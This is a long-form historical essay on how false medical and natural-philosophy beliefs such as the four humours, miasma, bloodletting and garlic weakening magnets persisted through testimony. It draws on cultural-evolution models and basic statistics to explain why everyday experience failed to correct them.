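# Long-lived false beliefs passed down by testimony, and how contact with the world corrected them

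## What humoral medicine and miasma theory claimed, and for how long

Humoral medicine held that health is a balance of four bodily fluids, or humours (blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile), and that illness is an imbalance among them. Greek physicians set it down around 400 BC, and doctors in Europe and the Islamic world taught it for about two thousand years. One of its best-known remedies was bloodletting by lancet, cupping or leeches. Miasma theory held that epidemic disease comes from the foul air given off by decaying matter. It has almost as long a history and was widely accepted until the late nineteenth century. Both doctrines were false, since excess black bile does not cause cancer and foul air does not cause cholera.

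Teachers passed humoral medicine on to students, who taught it to their own students, for more than eighty generations (at twenty-five years to a generation). The people who taught humoral medicine and miasma theory were mostly intelligent, and they treated the sick every day. Some also dissected animals and wrote down case histories. On a simple view of how people learn, a few decades of this work should have shown them that something was wrong.

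Those students received mostly testimony, meaning what a person learns from being told or from reading rather than from observing. Testimony is one part of cultural transmission, the passing of beliefs and practices between people and generations by teaching and copying. An apprentice can also learn without testimony, for example by copying the way his master holds a lancet. Contact with the world, as used here, means an observation or intervention whose result can go against the belief. A physician who opened a vein was intervening in the world, but he had no contact with it in this sense if he credited each recovery to the lancet and blamed each death on the violence of the disease, because no result could then have gone against bleeding.

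### The four fluids

The classic statement of the doctrine is *On the Nature of Man*, one of roughly sixty Greek treatises attributed to Hippocrates (c. 460–c. 370 BC). Its author held that a person is healthy when the four fluids are well mixed and in the right proportion, and in pain when there is too little or too much of one, or when one separates from the rest. According to *History of Medicine* (2002), the Hippocratic physicians were the first organised group to look for natural rather than supernatural causes of illness, so the doctrine began as part of an advance. It also attributed illness in large part to the patient's habits and surroundings.

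Each humour had two of the four qualities (hot, cold, wet, dry) and a season in which it increased. Galen of Pergamum, the second-century physician who did most to systematise the theory, linked particular disorders to each humour. The disorders below come from *The History of Medicine from Its Origin until the Nineteenth Century*, an old review of the surgical side of his scheme.

| Humour | Qualities | Season | Disorder it produced |
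|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | hot, wet | spring | phlegmon (an inflamed swelling) |
| Yellow bile | hot, dry | summer | erysipelas (a spreading red skin inflammation) |
| Black bile | cold, dry | autumn | cancer |
| Phlegm | cold, wet | winter | oedema (a watery swelling) |

The four personality types (sanguine, choleric, melancholic and phlegmatic) that popular accounts usually add to the humors came after Hippocrates, although *The history of bloodletting* (Greenstone, 2010) ascribes them to him. Even Galen used "temperament" chiefly for a person's bodily constitution. He thought that yellow bile made people sharp but denied that phlegm had any effect on character.

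Physicians worked out which humour was in surplus, then either removed some of it or tried to shift the body's balance in the opposite direction. They used purges and emetics to drive out the excess, and changed the patient's diet to alter which humours the body made, since they believed that warm foods tended to produce yellow bile and cold foods phlegm. Bleeding treated an excess of blood, but physicians could also use it for other surpluses because they believed that the blood in the veins carried a little of the other three humours. Stewart (2019), in *Bloodletting*, traces the general justification for these treatments to Galen's idea of plethora, an excess of humours that he thought lay behind most illness. Qatar Digital Library's *Galenic Humoral Pathology* puts diet, exercise, bathing and drugs ahead of bloodletting, which it describes as an occasional procedure.

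In 1921 the Swedish physician Robin Fåhræus suggested that the idea of the four humours came from watching blood settle. He noted that blood left standing in a glass vessel for about an hour separates into four layers: a dark clot at the bottom, then red cells, then a whitish band, then clear yellow serum. If this conjecture is right, the doctrine was less of an invention than the French physiologist Charles Richet thought in 1910, when he complained that two of the four humours were imaginary and asked who had ever seen the phlegm that the theory required.

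### Galen, and the road through Arabic and Latin

Galen (129–c. 200) treated gladiators and emperors. *The Middle Ages Contributions to Cardiovascular Medicine* describes how he combined the Greek medical books he found in the libraries of Pergamum and Alexandria with his own dissections of pigs and monkeys. He developed humoral theory into a system that could explain any illness and supply a treatment. He held that the body makes the humours from food, so diet, climate, age and season could all explain a surplus. He also held that drugs have the same four qualities as the humours, so a physician could treat a cold disorder with a hot medicine. He explained intermediate conditions by mixtures of humours. For example, he thought blood and bile together caused an inflammation between phlegmon and erysipelas.

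The old review treats it as a puzzle that Galen, an anatomist and experimenter, adopted a system "so foreign to all positive observation", and attributes this to the Platonic philosophy of his day. His choice is probably less puzzling than the review suggests, because he defended the humours with anatomical observations and his own cases as well as philosophy, and a scheme with a place for every disease will seldom lack cases that fit.

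Galen also had competitors. His *On the Sects for Beginners* describes rival schools of medicine in Rome quarrelling over method, and *Rationalism, Empiricism, and Evidence-Based Medicine* explains the dispute between two of them. The Empiricists trained their pupils to observe and refused to speculate about hidden causes, while the Rationalists wanted a causal theory to guide treatment. The Empiricists avoided believing in imaginary fluids, but without models to suggest new treatments, they had to wait for lucky finds. Galen offered both experience and an explanation, which must have been part of his appeal.

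Galen influenced later medicine as much through the books available to later readers as through his arguments. Greenstone puts his output at more than two million words. According to Explore Galen's *Greek Medicine before Galen*, his judgements on the Hippocratic writings guided later generations when they chose which fragile manuscripts to recopy. Readers who checked Galen against Hippocrates were therefore largely reading the Hippocratic works that Galen had recommended.

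Physicians in the Islamic world built their practice on this system. Ibn Sina, known in Latin as Avicenna, completed his five-book medical encyclopaedia, the *Canon of Medicine*, in 1025. In the next century Gerard of Cremona (1114–1187), who translated Arabic works in Toledo, put it into Latin, and that version reached medieval England. *Derek Jarman's medieval blood* traces one of the *Canon*'s claims, that gazing intently at something red sets the blood in motion, from Arabic into Gerard's Latin, then into an English version of 1929, and from there into a book by the film-maker Derek Jarman. Jarman's lines on the subject, which warn that a person with a nosebleed should never see red, closely echo the English version. A medieval student who learned the humours from the Latin *Canon* was also several steps removed from any patient, because he was reading a translation of an Arabic digest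 of Greek books, some of them commentaries on older Greek books. Unani physicians in the Indian subcontinent still practise Galenic medicine.

### Bad air

Miasma theory has the same origins. Hippocratic authors thought that winds, waters and soils disturbed the body's fluids. They believed that people in cities open to hot winds had bad digestion because phlegm ran down from the head, and that cities open to cold winds had more lung disease and nosebleeds. Later physicians narrowed the cause to the air, especially the vapours of rotting plants and animals. *Cuando el aire se hizo de dominio público* (Hernández-Flórez, 2024) points out that *malaria* means "bad air" and that *paludismo*, a Spanish name for the disease, comes from a word for marsh. For over two thousand years people thought that the fever came from swamps.

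People had good reason to blame foul air for disease. Malaria clusters around swamps because the mosquitoes that carry it breed in standing water. Cholera strikes hardest in filthy, crowded districts because it travels in water fouled by sewage. In both cases the smell and the disease share a source, so anyone who tracked them would have found a real correlation. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* explains why the true causes were so hard to find. A person who falls ill has done many things in the preceding days, and any of them might be the cause. Poverty, hunger, foul air and dirty water also occurred in the same streets, so comparing a poor district with a rich one could not separate their effects.

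*Epidemic Cholera*, an old medical article, shows how a physician weighed miasma theory before anyone knew what caused cholera. He noted that the disease prevailed in hot, humid places and in close, dirty, unventilated cities, and that it came in the same season as the fevers physicians already blamed on marsh air. He thought the theory fitted the facts far better than the rival explanations he had considered up to that point. But he declined to accept it, because cholera had appeared in dry places and at great heights, had sometimes continued through the winter, and had never occurred in many parts of the world with plenty of heat, moisture and decaying matter. His reasoning was good, but it did not lead him to the water supply, and the next hypothesis on his list was some change in the gases and "etherial" fluids of the atmosphere.

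*When filth became dangerous* summarises the usual account, in which the cholera epidemics of the early nineteenth century gave miasma theory new urgency and so helped establish the sanitary movement, whose reformers regulated waste removal and built sewers. This is hard to reconcile with the judgement in *How did we get here* that the theory offered little basis for recommendations on controlling infection. The theory identified no specific agent, which is a real defect, but it implied that cities should remove their filth, which was useful advice against cholera.

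### Dates

| | First statement | Height | First serious test | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humoral medicine | c. 400 BC, *On the Nature of Man* | from Galen (2nd century AD) to the 16th century | Vesalius's dissections (1543) and Harvey's work on the circulation (1628) | between the 18th and the mid-19th century |
| Bloodletting | Egypt, about 3,000 years ago | early 19th century in Europe | Pierre Louis's study of pneumonia patients, early 19th century | late 19th century, with survivals into the 20th |
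| Miasma theory | 5th century BC, Hippocratic writings on air and place | early to mid-19th century | John Snow's cholera investigations (1849–1855) | late 19th century, after the work of Pasteur and Koch |

Most of these dates are approximate, and those in the last column are the least certain. For the end of humoral medicine, the National Library of Medicine gives "until at least the 1700s", the Royal College of Physicians' *Science or Superstition* gives the start of the industrial era, and *History of Medicine* gives the middle of the nineteenth century. The sources probably differ on what counts as an end, since a theory can stop guiding research long before every practitioner stops thinking in its terms. Vesalius overturned Galen's anatomy and Harvey his physiology of the blood, but neither set out to look for black bile, so their work tested the humoral theory only indirectly.

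Attacking a doctrine is also different from testing it. The Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont denounced bleeding in the seventeenth century: "I see a blood-stained Moloch presiding at the councils of physicians." According to *Medical History from the Earliest Times* (1893), he argued that blood never putrefies in a living body, that heat is only a symptom, and that fever is the anger of a governing spirit, the Archeus, which bleeding weakens and irritates. He was right that bleeding did harm, but he had replaced one unobservable cause with another.

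### Theory and practice

People were letting blood some six centuries before the Greeks wrote down the humoral theory that would justify it. The practice also outlasted the theory, and it peaked in Europe when the theory was already in decline. By then its defenders had reasons that didn't depend on the humours. Benjamin Rush (1745–1813), the Philadelphia physician, thought that all fevers came from an "irregular convulsive action of the blood vessels" and bled his patients heavily to calm it. François Broussais (1772–1838), in Paris, traced fevers to inflamed organs and placed leeches on the skin above them. Greenstone reports that Paris alone used five to six million leeches a year in the 1830s. Stewart adds that a 1923 edition of William Osler's medical textbook still recommended bleeding, but his source is a library exhibit, and Osler had died in 1919.

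Refuting a theory did not automatically end the practice based on it. Greenstone observes that bloodletting continued after Vesalius and Harvey exposed Galen's errors, and declined only after physicians compared patients' outcomes. The practices based on miasma theory were worth keeping. After it gave way to germ theory, the doctrine that specific living organisms cause specific infectious diseases, health officials kept removing waste and purifying water, now with a better reason.

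The false belief about bloodletting was that it helps most sick people. But doctors today still draw blood to treat haemochromatosis (an inherited overload of iron) and polycythaemia vera (an excess of red cells).

### What makes a case of this kind

A belief counts as a long-lived error passed down by testimony if it was false, the people who held it learned it mostly from others, and it lasted for generations. The second condition excludes the everyday belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, because anyone can form it by looking up. The third excludes Broussais's theory of fevers, which rose and faded within several decades. Galen is a borderline case, since he inherited the humours from books but spent a career checking them, as he thought, against bodies. The physicians who learned the humours from his work a thousand years later clearly qualify.

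The believers were not foolish. They had no microscopes, and the theory they inherited was coherent and endorsed by the best physicians they knew of. Greenstone quotes two medical writers, Kerridge and Lowe, who insist that the long survival of bloodletting "is not an intellectual anomaly" and that the social, economic and intellectual pressures behind it still shape medicine. He also asks how today's use of antibiotics will look in a hundred years. Hindsight also makes the critics who turned out to be right look as if they had known why, but van Helmont did not.

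Historians also dispute how uniform the doctrines were. Among the Hippocratic writings, only *On the Nature of Man* contains the canonical set of four humours. *On Diseases IV* lists blood, phlegm, bile and water, other treatises use two humours, and some do not discuss the theory at all. The "Hippocratic" doctrine owes much of its standing to Galen, who promoted *On the Nature of Man* as the authentic voice of Hippocrates. There is a case that the importance of humoral imbalance in Renaissance medicine is largely a myth of later historians, and that physicians at the bedside thought mostly about morbid matter, fluxes and obstructed excretions. Nineteenth-century opinion on epidemics was also mixed. Many doctors took a position between the miasmatists and their opponents, holding that a disease such as cholera was not contagious in healthy air but might become so in impure air. The claim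 that one fixed theory ruled for two thousand years is therefore too strong, but for most of that time a learned physician in Europe or the Islamic world would have explained a fever by the state of the patient's fluids and thought that opening a vein was sometimes the right treatment.

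## How an error is copied from one generation to the next

A medical student at Bologna in 1300 who doubted the doctrine of the four humours could consider who believed it and how many people did, and both would have reassured him that it was true. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out what happens to beliefs when learners rely on such clues. They used methods from population genetics to track the share of people who hold a belief from one generation to the next, as a geneticist tracks a gene variant.

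### Copying admired people and copying the majority

Prestige bias is a tendency to copy the beliefs of admired people. Henrich (2001) stresses that it operates whatever the belief is. His example is that Americans will wear a cologne because Michael Jordan wears it, although the cologne probably doesn't help him play basketball. A young hunter usually can't tell which of the best hunter's practices make him successful, so he may do well to copy all of them, though he will also pick up some useless ones. Similarly, readers who rightly trusted Galen on the course of a nerve had no easy way to see that he was less reliable on black bile.

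Conformist transmission is a tendency to adopt the majority belief more often than its share of the population alone would predict. Suppose that 60 per cent of a town believes in bloodletting. If each newcomer copies one townsman picked at random, about 60 per cent of the newcomers will believe in it, and the share will not change. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* notes that social psychologists would probably call this conformity, since most newcomers go along with the majority. In Boyd and Richerson's sense, it is unbiased copying. A conformist newcomer adopts the belief with a probability above 60 per cent, so the majority grows.

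*Model 5*, an online tutorial on cultural evolution, works through a model in which each learner looks at three people chosen at random. The learner adopts a belief if all three hold it and doesn't if none of them do. If two hold it, he adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3, and if only one does, with probability 1/3 − D/3. D is the strength of conformity, from 0 (unbiased copying) to 1 (always siding with the majority). If a share p of the population holds the belief, the average over these cases gives a share of p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1) in the next generation. When D is above 0, the belief therefore spreads if more than half the people hold it and declines if fewer than half do. In the tutorial's simulations of 1,000 people with D at 1, a belief that starts at 55 per cent usually ends up held by everyone, while an otherwise identical belief that starts at 45 per cent usually dies out.

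Beliefs also differ in how attractive they are in themselves. Let s stand for a belief's own advantage, meaning how much more readily people who compare it with its rival switch to it than away from it. The change in its share per generation is then

change in p = p(1 − p)[s + D(2p − 1)]

Suppose one person in ten holds a belief that is truer than its rival, and D, the strength of conformity, is 0.3. Conformity contributes 0.3 × (0.2 − 1), or −0.24, so the belief spreads only if s, its advantage on the merits, exceeds 0.24. If s is 0.2, the belief's share falls from 10 per cent to about 9.6 in one generation and keeps falling, even though people who compare the two beliefs on their merits tend to prefer it. If s is 0.3, the share grows by about half a percentage point in the first generation, compared with 2.7 points without conformity. Henrich derives the share above which a belief spreads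 unaided, which in this notation is 1/2 − s/(2D). With s at 0.2 and D at 0.3, that is one person in six.

Henrich thinks that conformity is real but weak. If it carried more than half the weight in learners' minds, nothing rare could spread, and many rare things have. His evidence that it exists is that many innovations spread slowly at first. In one case, farmers took nine years to go from the first plantings of hybrid seed to 20 per cent adoption, and only six more to reach 99 per cent. This evidence is fairly weak, since farmers waiting to see their neighbours' harvests might produce much the same curve. The formula also has limits. *Conformity in mate choice* points out that learners who see only three people often misjudge which belief the majority holds, whereas people in experiments can respond very sharply to majorities near 50 per cent. The numbers above therefore only illustrate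 a mechanism, since nobody has measured D for medieval physicians.

More importantly, s does not measure truth. A belief's s rises when an admired person holds it or when it fits what people already think, but being true raises s only to the extent that people can tell. At the bedside they mostly couldn't, because many patients recover regardless of treatment. A physician who thought in 1500 that bleeding was useless therefore had few allies and could show little visible advantage, and any conformity among his colleagues worked against him.

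### Ten reports or one

Following the majority works well when its members reached their views independently. Suppose a traveller reports that a certain bark cures fever, and that such a report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. His report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3. A report from a second person who tried the bark separately multiplies them by 3 again, and ten such reports multiply them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If the odds began at 1 to 1,000, they are now about 59 to 1 in favour.

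Now suppose that only the traveller tried the bark and nine authors wrote down what he said. They would have written the same thing whether or not the bark worked, so their reports don't change the odds. Only the traveller's report does, raising them from one in a thousand to three in a thousand. The two cases look the same to a reader, who finds ten books that agree.

Real copyists fall somewhere in between. Suppose each of the nine authors had a one-in-ten chance of noticing a false claim and dropping it, and would always have passed on a true one. Each copy is then slightly more likely if the claim is true, and the nine together multiply the odds that it is true by about 2.6. Including the original report raises that factor to 7.7, which is useful but far below the 59,049 that ten independent reports would give. To calculate this, a reader needs to know where each author got the claim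 and whether he checked it, and old books often omit both.

### Garlic and magnets

Around AD 100 the Greek writer Plutarch wrote that a magnet rubbed with garlic no longer attracts iron. He treated this as common knowledge and used it as an example of antipathy, a natural hostility between two substances. In the next century the astronomer Ptolemy wrote that "if garlic be rubbed on the magnet, iron will experience no attraction" (English version quoted by the Davidson Institute). Garlic has no such effect, but authors repeated the claim for some fifteen centuries.

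*Magnets and garlic* (Sander 2020) argues that the belief that garlic stops a magnet from attracting iron probably began with a misreading. Pliny's *Natural History*, finished a little before Plutarch wrote, has a sentence in which a magnet attracts iron and "another" (*alio*) stone drives it away. The Latin for "with garlic" is *allio*, which Romans more often spelled with a single l, so a reader could confuse the two even in a correctly copied text. A Venetian edition of 1507 prints *allio*. But the first printed edition of 1469 and the three manuscripts that Sander spot-checked all have *alio*, nobody has shown that Plutarch knew Pliny's book, and the ancient authors who mention the effect all wrote in Greek. Sander's main evidence for a link to Pliny is the *Geoponica*, a tenth-century Byzantine farming manual. The Greek verb it uses can mean that the garlic-rubbed magnet repels iron,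 as in the misread Pliny. The argument is ingenious but indirect, and the origin of the belief remains a conjecture.

Medieval authors mostly copied the claim into lists of the properties of stones and plants, but some tried to explain it. Averroes, the twelfth-century philosopher, held that garlic alters the composition of the magnet's matter. Around 1300 the physician Pietro d'Abano reported that he could not observe the effect, "unless, perhaps, the magnet is laid in goat's blood for an entire day". In the *Geoponica*, goat's blood had restored a magnet that garlic had weakened, so at some point the remedy had become part of the cause. Chevalier (2026) takes d'Abano's remark as a sign that authority and observation could coexist. The remark also gave believers a way to excuse a failed trial, and later writers added others. The Jesuit Franciscus Toletus suggested that garlic that failed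 to work had too little heat. Fortunio Liceti thought that only some kinds of magnet were vulnerable, and old ones more so. Alexander Ross, writing in 1652, supposed that the ancients had hotter garlic. Sander defends these explanations as hard to prove but not irrational. Each is reasonable on its own, but someone who accepts them all can explain away any failed trial.

Gerolamo Cardano denied in print in 1554 that garlic weakens a magnet. The better-known refutation is by Giambattista della Porta, a Neapolitan writer on natural magic, who had repeated the story uncritically in 1558 and devoted a chapter to disproving it in 1589. In the English translation, *Natural magick in twenty books*, he cites Plutarch, Ptolemy and the common opinion of seamen that onions and garlic are at odds with the magnet. According to the Science History Institute, a rumour that sailors had to give up both foods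 to protect the compass comes from the same ancient claim. Della Porta ate garlic and breathed and belched on the magnet, then smeared it with the juice, and it pulled iron as well as before. The sailors he asked told him they would sooner lose their lives than go without onions and garlic. A few pages later, he reports that goat's blood does not restore a magnet's lost strength, which he had also tested.

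He then announced a discovery of his own, that a steel needle rubbed on a diamond turns to the north. This was also false. William Gilbert, physician to Elizabeth I, reported in *De Magnete* (1600) that he had tried it with seventy-five diamonds before many witnesses and never seen it happen. Gilbert seems to have added no famous trial on garlic, but he argued that authors passed such errors from book to book because they copied to fill huge volumes.

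Sander found that writers copied the refutation from one another, just as they copied the error. Anselmus de Boodt, Ulisse Aldrovandi and Bernardo Cesi all rejected the garlic effect on della Porta's authority, and della Porta had taken much of his material on magnets from a manuscript by the Jesuit Leonardo Garzoni, who had already called the effect contrary to experience. Della Porta and Cesi each denied the effect when discussing magnets but used it as an example elsewhere. In 1615 Alessandro degli Angeli wrote that garlic weakens the magnet "as we learn from daily experience". So readers could not safely rely on the number of writers who claimed to have seen something, because a writer could copy that claim too.

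The claim that garlic disables magnets was also useful to authors even if it was false. Physicians cited it to illustrate how a bodily power could fail. In 1562 the Lutheran pastor Johann Mathesius preached to Saxon miners that Christ draws hearts as a magnet draws iron, unless sin has smeared them with garlic. He read a mineralogist's chapter on magnets beforehand and asked an astronomer to check the sermon's science, but neither knew that Cardano had denied the claim. Cardano excused Ptolemy for using it, arguing that people choose examples to help pupils understand, whether or not the examples are right.

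Daryn Lehoux, a historian of ancient science, defends the believers in *What Did the Romans Know?* (2012). On his account, Plutarch's contemporaries classed magnets and garlic together as things with sympathies and antipathies, so they expected garlic to interfere with magnets. People today classify magnets differently and dismiss the claim at once, usually without testing it, because they don't think garlic could affect magnetism. They learned that from testimony too. Lehoux's account seems right, and it leaves people today little reason to feel superior to Plutarch.

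Lehoux's defence is less convincing as an account of why the belief ended. David Wootton, another historian, objects that della Porta could affirm the antipathy in one chapter and disprove the effect in another, so a change of categories can't be the full explanation. He gives more weight to printing, which let one man's trial reach readers all over Europe. Sander replies that Cardano's denial had already appeared in a best-seller decades earlier, and that few people saw a need to test the claim until they began to study the magnet for its own sake. The defence therefore works for a reader in AD 100, who had many stranger marvels to wonder about, but much less well for degli Angeli, who invoked an experience he can't have had.

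### Bloodletting without Galen

The garlic claim appealed to people only because of its authors and its usefulness as a figure of speech. Bloodletting may be different. Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier (2015) considered whether bloodletting succeeded because it worked, because prestigious sources such as the ancient physicians vouched for it, or because something in human psychology makes it attractive. They tested these explanations using a large archive of ethnographic reports and three experiments.

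In the archive they found that many unrelated cultures around the world let blood, for different complaints and by different methods. The first two explanations fit this badly. If bleeding had cured something, healers would probably have settled on using it for the same complaint. And Galen's reputation can't explain bleeding among people who had never heard of him, such as the early Egyptians.

The researchers used transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it, the next person reads that retelling and retells it in turn, and so on. The participants lived in the United States, where bloodletting is not a customary remedy. In the first two experiments, stories that involved bloodletting survived longer than stories about other common therapies, and the versions of bloodletting that survived best were also the most common worldwide. In the third, a story about an accidental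 cut could turn into a story about bloodletting as people retold it. The researchers concluded that some universal features of the mind make the practice attractive.

In the formula, bleeding has a positive s of its own. If that s is larger than D, the practice can spread from a single person through a whole population without a famous physician behind it. *Talk by Helena Miton*, a lecture summary, contrasts bloodletting with vaccination, which works well but which many people resist, also for psychological reasons.

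The survey is stronger evidence than the experiments. Americans may not bleed their sick, but many have learned of the practice in school or from films, and a half-familiar remedy is probably easier to retell. Remembering a story about a treatment is also different from agreeing to undergo it. The argument still leaves a large role for prestige, because a universal liking for bleeding would not explain why European physicians bled patients for the particular reasons they did, or why they kept quoting Galen in support.

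Miton and her colleagues belong to a school of thought that holds that people rebuild ideas in their own heads more than they copy them, so retellings drift towards what people find natural. Its members had doubted that culture is ever copied as faithfully as genes are. Henrich and Boyd (2002) replied that a population can copy accurately even when individuals copy very inaccurately. For example, if a learner misunderstands each teacher one time in five, but hears three teachers separately and adopts the version that at least two of them seemed to give, his error rate falls to about one in ten. Both sides could be right about humoral medicine. Popular remedies may have drifted towards what people found natural, while the medical schools, with a written text and many teachers, kept their students close to Galen.

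### When copying pays

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers built a simple model of why people copy each other so much when copying lets errors through so easily. Some people in the model learn for themselves, which takes effort but gives them the right answer. Others copy a random member of the previous generation without effort. Occasionally the world changes, and the old right answer becomes wrong.

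While copiers are rare, they nearly always copy someone who found the answer independently. They are right most of the time without the effort of finding out, so they do better than independent learners and their numbers grow. As copiers become common, they more often copy each other, so their information is older and they are wrong more often. The population settles where the two groups do equally well. Suppose the right answer is worth 1, the effort of finding it takes away 0.3, and the world changes in one generation out of ten. The mix then settles at about 74 per cent copiers, who are right 70 per cent of the time. Copiers and independent learners both average 0.7, which is also what everyone would average if nobody copied.

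So copying is advantageous when finding out takes a lot of effort relative to the value of the answer and the world changes slowly. If the world in the example changes only once in a hundred generations, copiers make up about 98 per cent of the population. Weighing effort against value also explains the garlic case reasonably well. A trial took only one clove, but a theologian who used the belief as a metaphor gained almost nothing from knowing the result.

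In Rogers's model, independent learners always find the truth if they make the effort. Galen put great effort into studying medicine and still believed in the four humours. The errors in Rogers's model are also answers that were once right and have gone out of date, whereas the doctrine of humours was wrong from the start. *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) has a model that is closer to the case of medicine. Its people learn from others and then look at the world for themselves, and the quality of the evidence they see ranges from 0.5, where it gives them no information, to 1.

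Henrich and Boyd wanted to know whether natural selection would make such people conformists. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby had objected that it should not, because conformity strong enough to keep groups distinct would also preserve harmful beliefs after the world had changed and keep out better ones. In Henrich and Boyd's simulations, selection favoured conformity over a wide range of conditions, and wherever people came to rely heavily on copying, they also became conformists. Tooby's worry could still apply to any particular belief, because a rule that serves people well on average can keep some of them in error for a very long time. The risk is presumably greatest where the quality of observation is near 0.5.

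Boyd and Richerson later also answered Rogers, arguing that copying does leave people better off if they copy only when their own observations are unclear, or if each generation can improve on what it inherits.

### Cassava

Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd illustrate that second possibility with an early human who learns to strike flakes from a stone. If her companions have to discover the technique for themselves, any improvement she makes is lost when she dies. If they can copy her, the next person starts from the improved version, and after enough generations the group has techniques that no individual could have invented. *Book Review*, a blog post on Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), reports his conclusion that even educated modern people could not work out how to make fire and stone tools by intelligence alone.

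His best example is cassava, a root crop whose bitter varieties release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon grate the roots and wash them to separate the fibre, the starch and the liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for about two more days before baking them. A cook could not easily discover why the extra steps matter. Boiling alone would remove most of the bitterness and the immediate sickness, and would save hours of work. The remaining cyanide does its harm over years, so she would have no reason to blame a change in the recipe. A cook who experimented sensibly would therefore drop the extra steps and slowly poison her family, while one who copied her mother would be safe. The Portuguese carried cassava to Africa in the sixteenth century without the Amazonian methods, and people in parts of Africa still suffer from chronic cyanide poisoning.

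A young physician who bled his patients because his teachers did was following the same policy as the Tukanoan daughter. He could not see how the treatment worked, everyone he respected used it, and his own experience gave him no good reason to stop. So Henrich's argument is a good one against discarding old practices merely because nobody can explain them, but it can't show that any particular one is useful. Copying can also keep improvements out. In their 1998 paper, Henrich and Boyd ask why the peoples of New Guinea don't put feathers on their arrows, although feathers make arrows fly better and the coastal peoples have probably seen feathered arrows for centuries.

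The two cases probably differ in the comparisons people could make. On Henrich's account, nobody had to understand cyanide, because families who skipped steps were sicker over the years than families who did not, and people tend to copy the healthy and successful. This is a plausible reconstruction, but nobody watched it happen in the Amazon. It requires that some families do things differently and that the difference noticeably affects their health. Where every respectable physician bled his fever patients, a family had few similar neighbours who had not been bled to compare itself with.

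## Why everyday experience did not expose the errors

A family could learn little about a treatment from watching one patient. A physician watched hundreds, but he still saw mostly good results, because most illnesses end by themselves. Most patients with a cold or a common fever recover after some days whatever the treatment, so a healer who bled them on the third day could usually report a recovery by the tenth.

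### Four successes in five

Suppose that 85 per cent of people with a certain fever recover without treatment, and that bleeding lowers the figure to 80 per cent. A healer who bleeds all his fever patients sees four in five recover. He cannot tell that more would have recovered without bleeding, because he has no comparison group of similar patients who were not bled.

A physician who bleeds his patients learns little from his failures. Of every hundred patients he bleeds, twenty fail to recover, and if bleeding never saves anyone, fifteen of those would have failed to recover anyway. If he blamed the disease each time, he would be right in three cases out of four, and nothing would distinguish the five patients who would have recovered without bleeding.

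A more careful healer might toss a coin for each of 200 patients and bleed about half of them. On average 85 in a hundred would recover without bleeding and 80 with it, but luck varies, and about one time in five the bled group would do at least as well as the other. To see how many patients he needs, suppose he wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (80 per cent power), and accepts a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference in either direction when none exists (a 5 per cent two-sided test). If p₁ and p₂ are the two recovery rates, the number of patients in each group is

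n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With recovery rates of 0.85 and 0.80, n is about 900 patients in each group. A healer who saw a hundred such patients a year would need eighteen years and written records of the outcomes.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a small effect takes far more patients. If the harm from bleeding were only 2.5 points instead of 5, each group would need about 3,400 patients. But if a remedy raised recovery from 20 per cent to 80, a dozen or so in each group would be enough. A healer can therefore learn from experience about remedies with large effects, but very little about the rest.

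A physician who bled some patients and not others usually had a reason, and that reason could bias any comparison between the two groups. In 1793 Benjamin Rush, the Philadelphia physician who bled heavily for fevers, told the public to draw blood if the patient's pulse was full or tense, and to give wine and tonics if it became weak. Anyone who followed this advice would have bled the stronger patients, who probably had a better chance of recovery to begin with.

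Relying on a remedy also leaves people with fewer untreated cases to learn from. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014), in *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, asked people to treat patients in an imaginary medical scenario with a medicine that did nothing. The more often people used it, the more likely they were to believe that it worked. Someone who nearly always gives the medicine sees many recoveries after it and hardly any without it. Nobody in the experiment was really ill, so it doesn't show how a frightened family would reason, but fear seems unlikely to improve their reasoning.

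### Calling the healer on the worst day

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme states to be followed by milder ones. It matters most for illnesses that come and go, such as rheumatism. Suppose a man's joint pain varies around an average of 5 on a ten-point scale, and about half of any departure from that average remains a week later. He sends for the healer when the pain reaches 8. A week later the pain will average about 6.5, even if the healer does nothing. If bleeding makes it half a point worse, it will average about 7, and both men will remember that the pain fell after the bleeding.

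The effect comes from the patient's choice of day. A healer who visited him on random days would find him getting worse as often as getting better. This effect may explain several testimonials that Rush collected. One man credited the bleeding and purging he had for yellow fever with relieving his chronic rheumatism, and a bookseller said the same treatments had relieved a long-standing pain in his side.

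People today reason in the same way. *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions* (2024) reports a survey in which people read scenarios about various conditions and tended to want to continue a treatment if some improvement had followed it, whether or not the treatment had caused the improvement. According to *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness*, doctors are more optimistic about treatments than published trials justify, perhaps partly because they credit treatments with improvements that come from natural healing and regression to the mean.

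### What Rush counted in 1793

Yellow fever broke out in Philadelphia in August 1793 and killed perhaps five thousand people. Rush had some successes early in the month, but after 20 August he found that the gentle purges he knew from an earlier epidemic did not work. He then tried tonics, including wine and Peruvian bark, but ten of the thirteen patients who received them died. He added cold baths, and three out of four patients died. Rush gave up both treatments and reported the results frankly in *An account of the bilious remitting yellow fever* (1794). He thought that the three survivors of the thirteen would have recovered sooner "had the cure been trusted to nature".

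He then reread a manuscript on an epidemic in Virginia in 1741, in which a Dr Mitchell described purging patients who had hardly any pulse and seeing their strength return. Rush began to give large doses of calomel (a mercury compound) with jalap (a purgative root). Four of the first five patients who took this mixture recovered, and one of them had been so ill that a neighbour complained about the lack of funeral preparations. He soon added bleeding. On 10 September he thanked God in his notebook that he had lost none of the hundred patients he had visited or prescribed for that day.

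We can learn very little about the treatment from that count. Yellow fever often took a week to kill, and Rush expected the dangerous vomiting on about the fifth day. His practice was growing very fast, so many of the hundred must have been in the first days of their illness. To learn how many he had saved, he would have had to follow all of them until they recovered or died.

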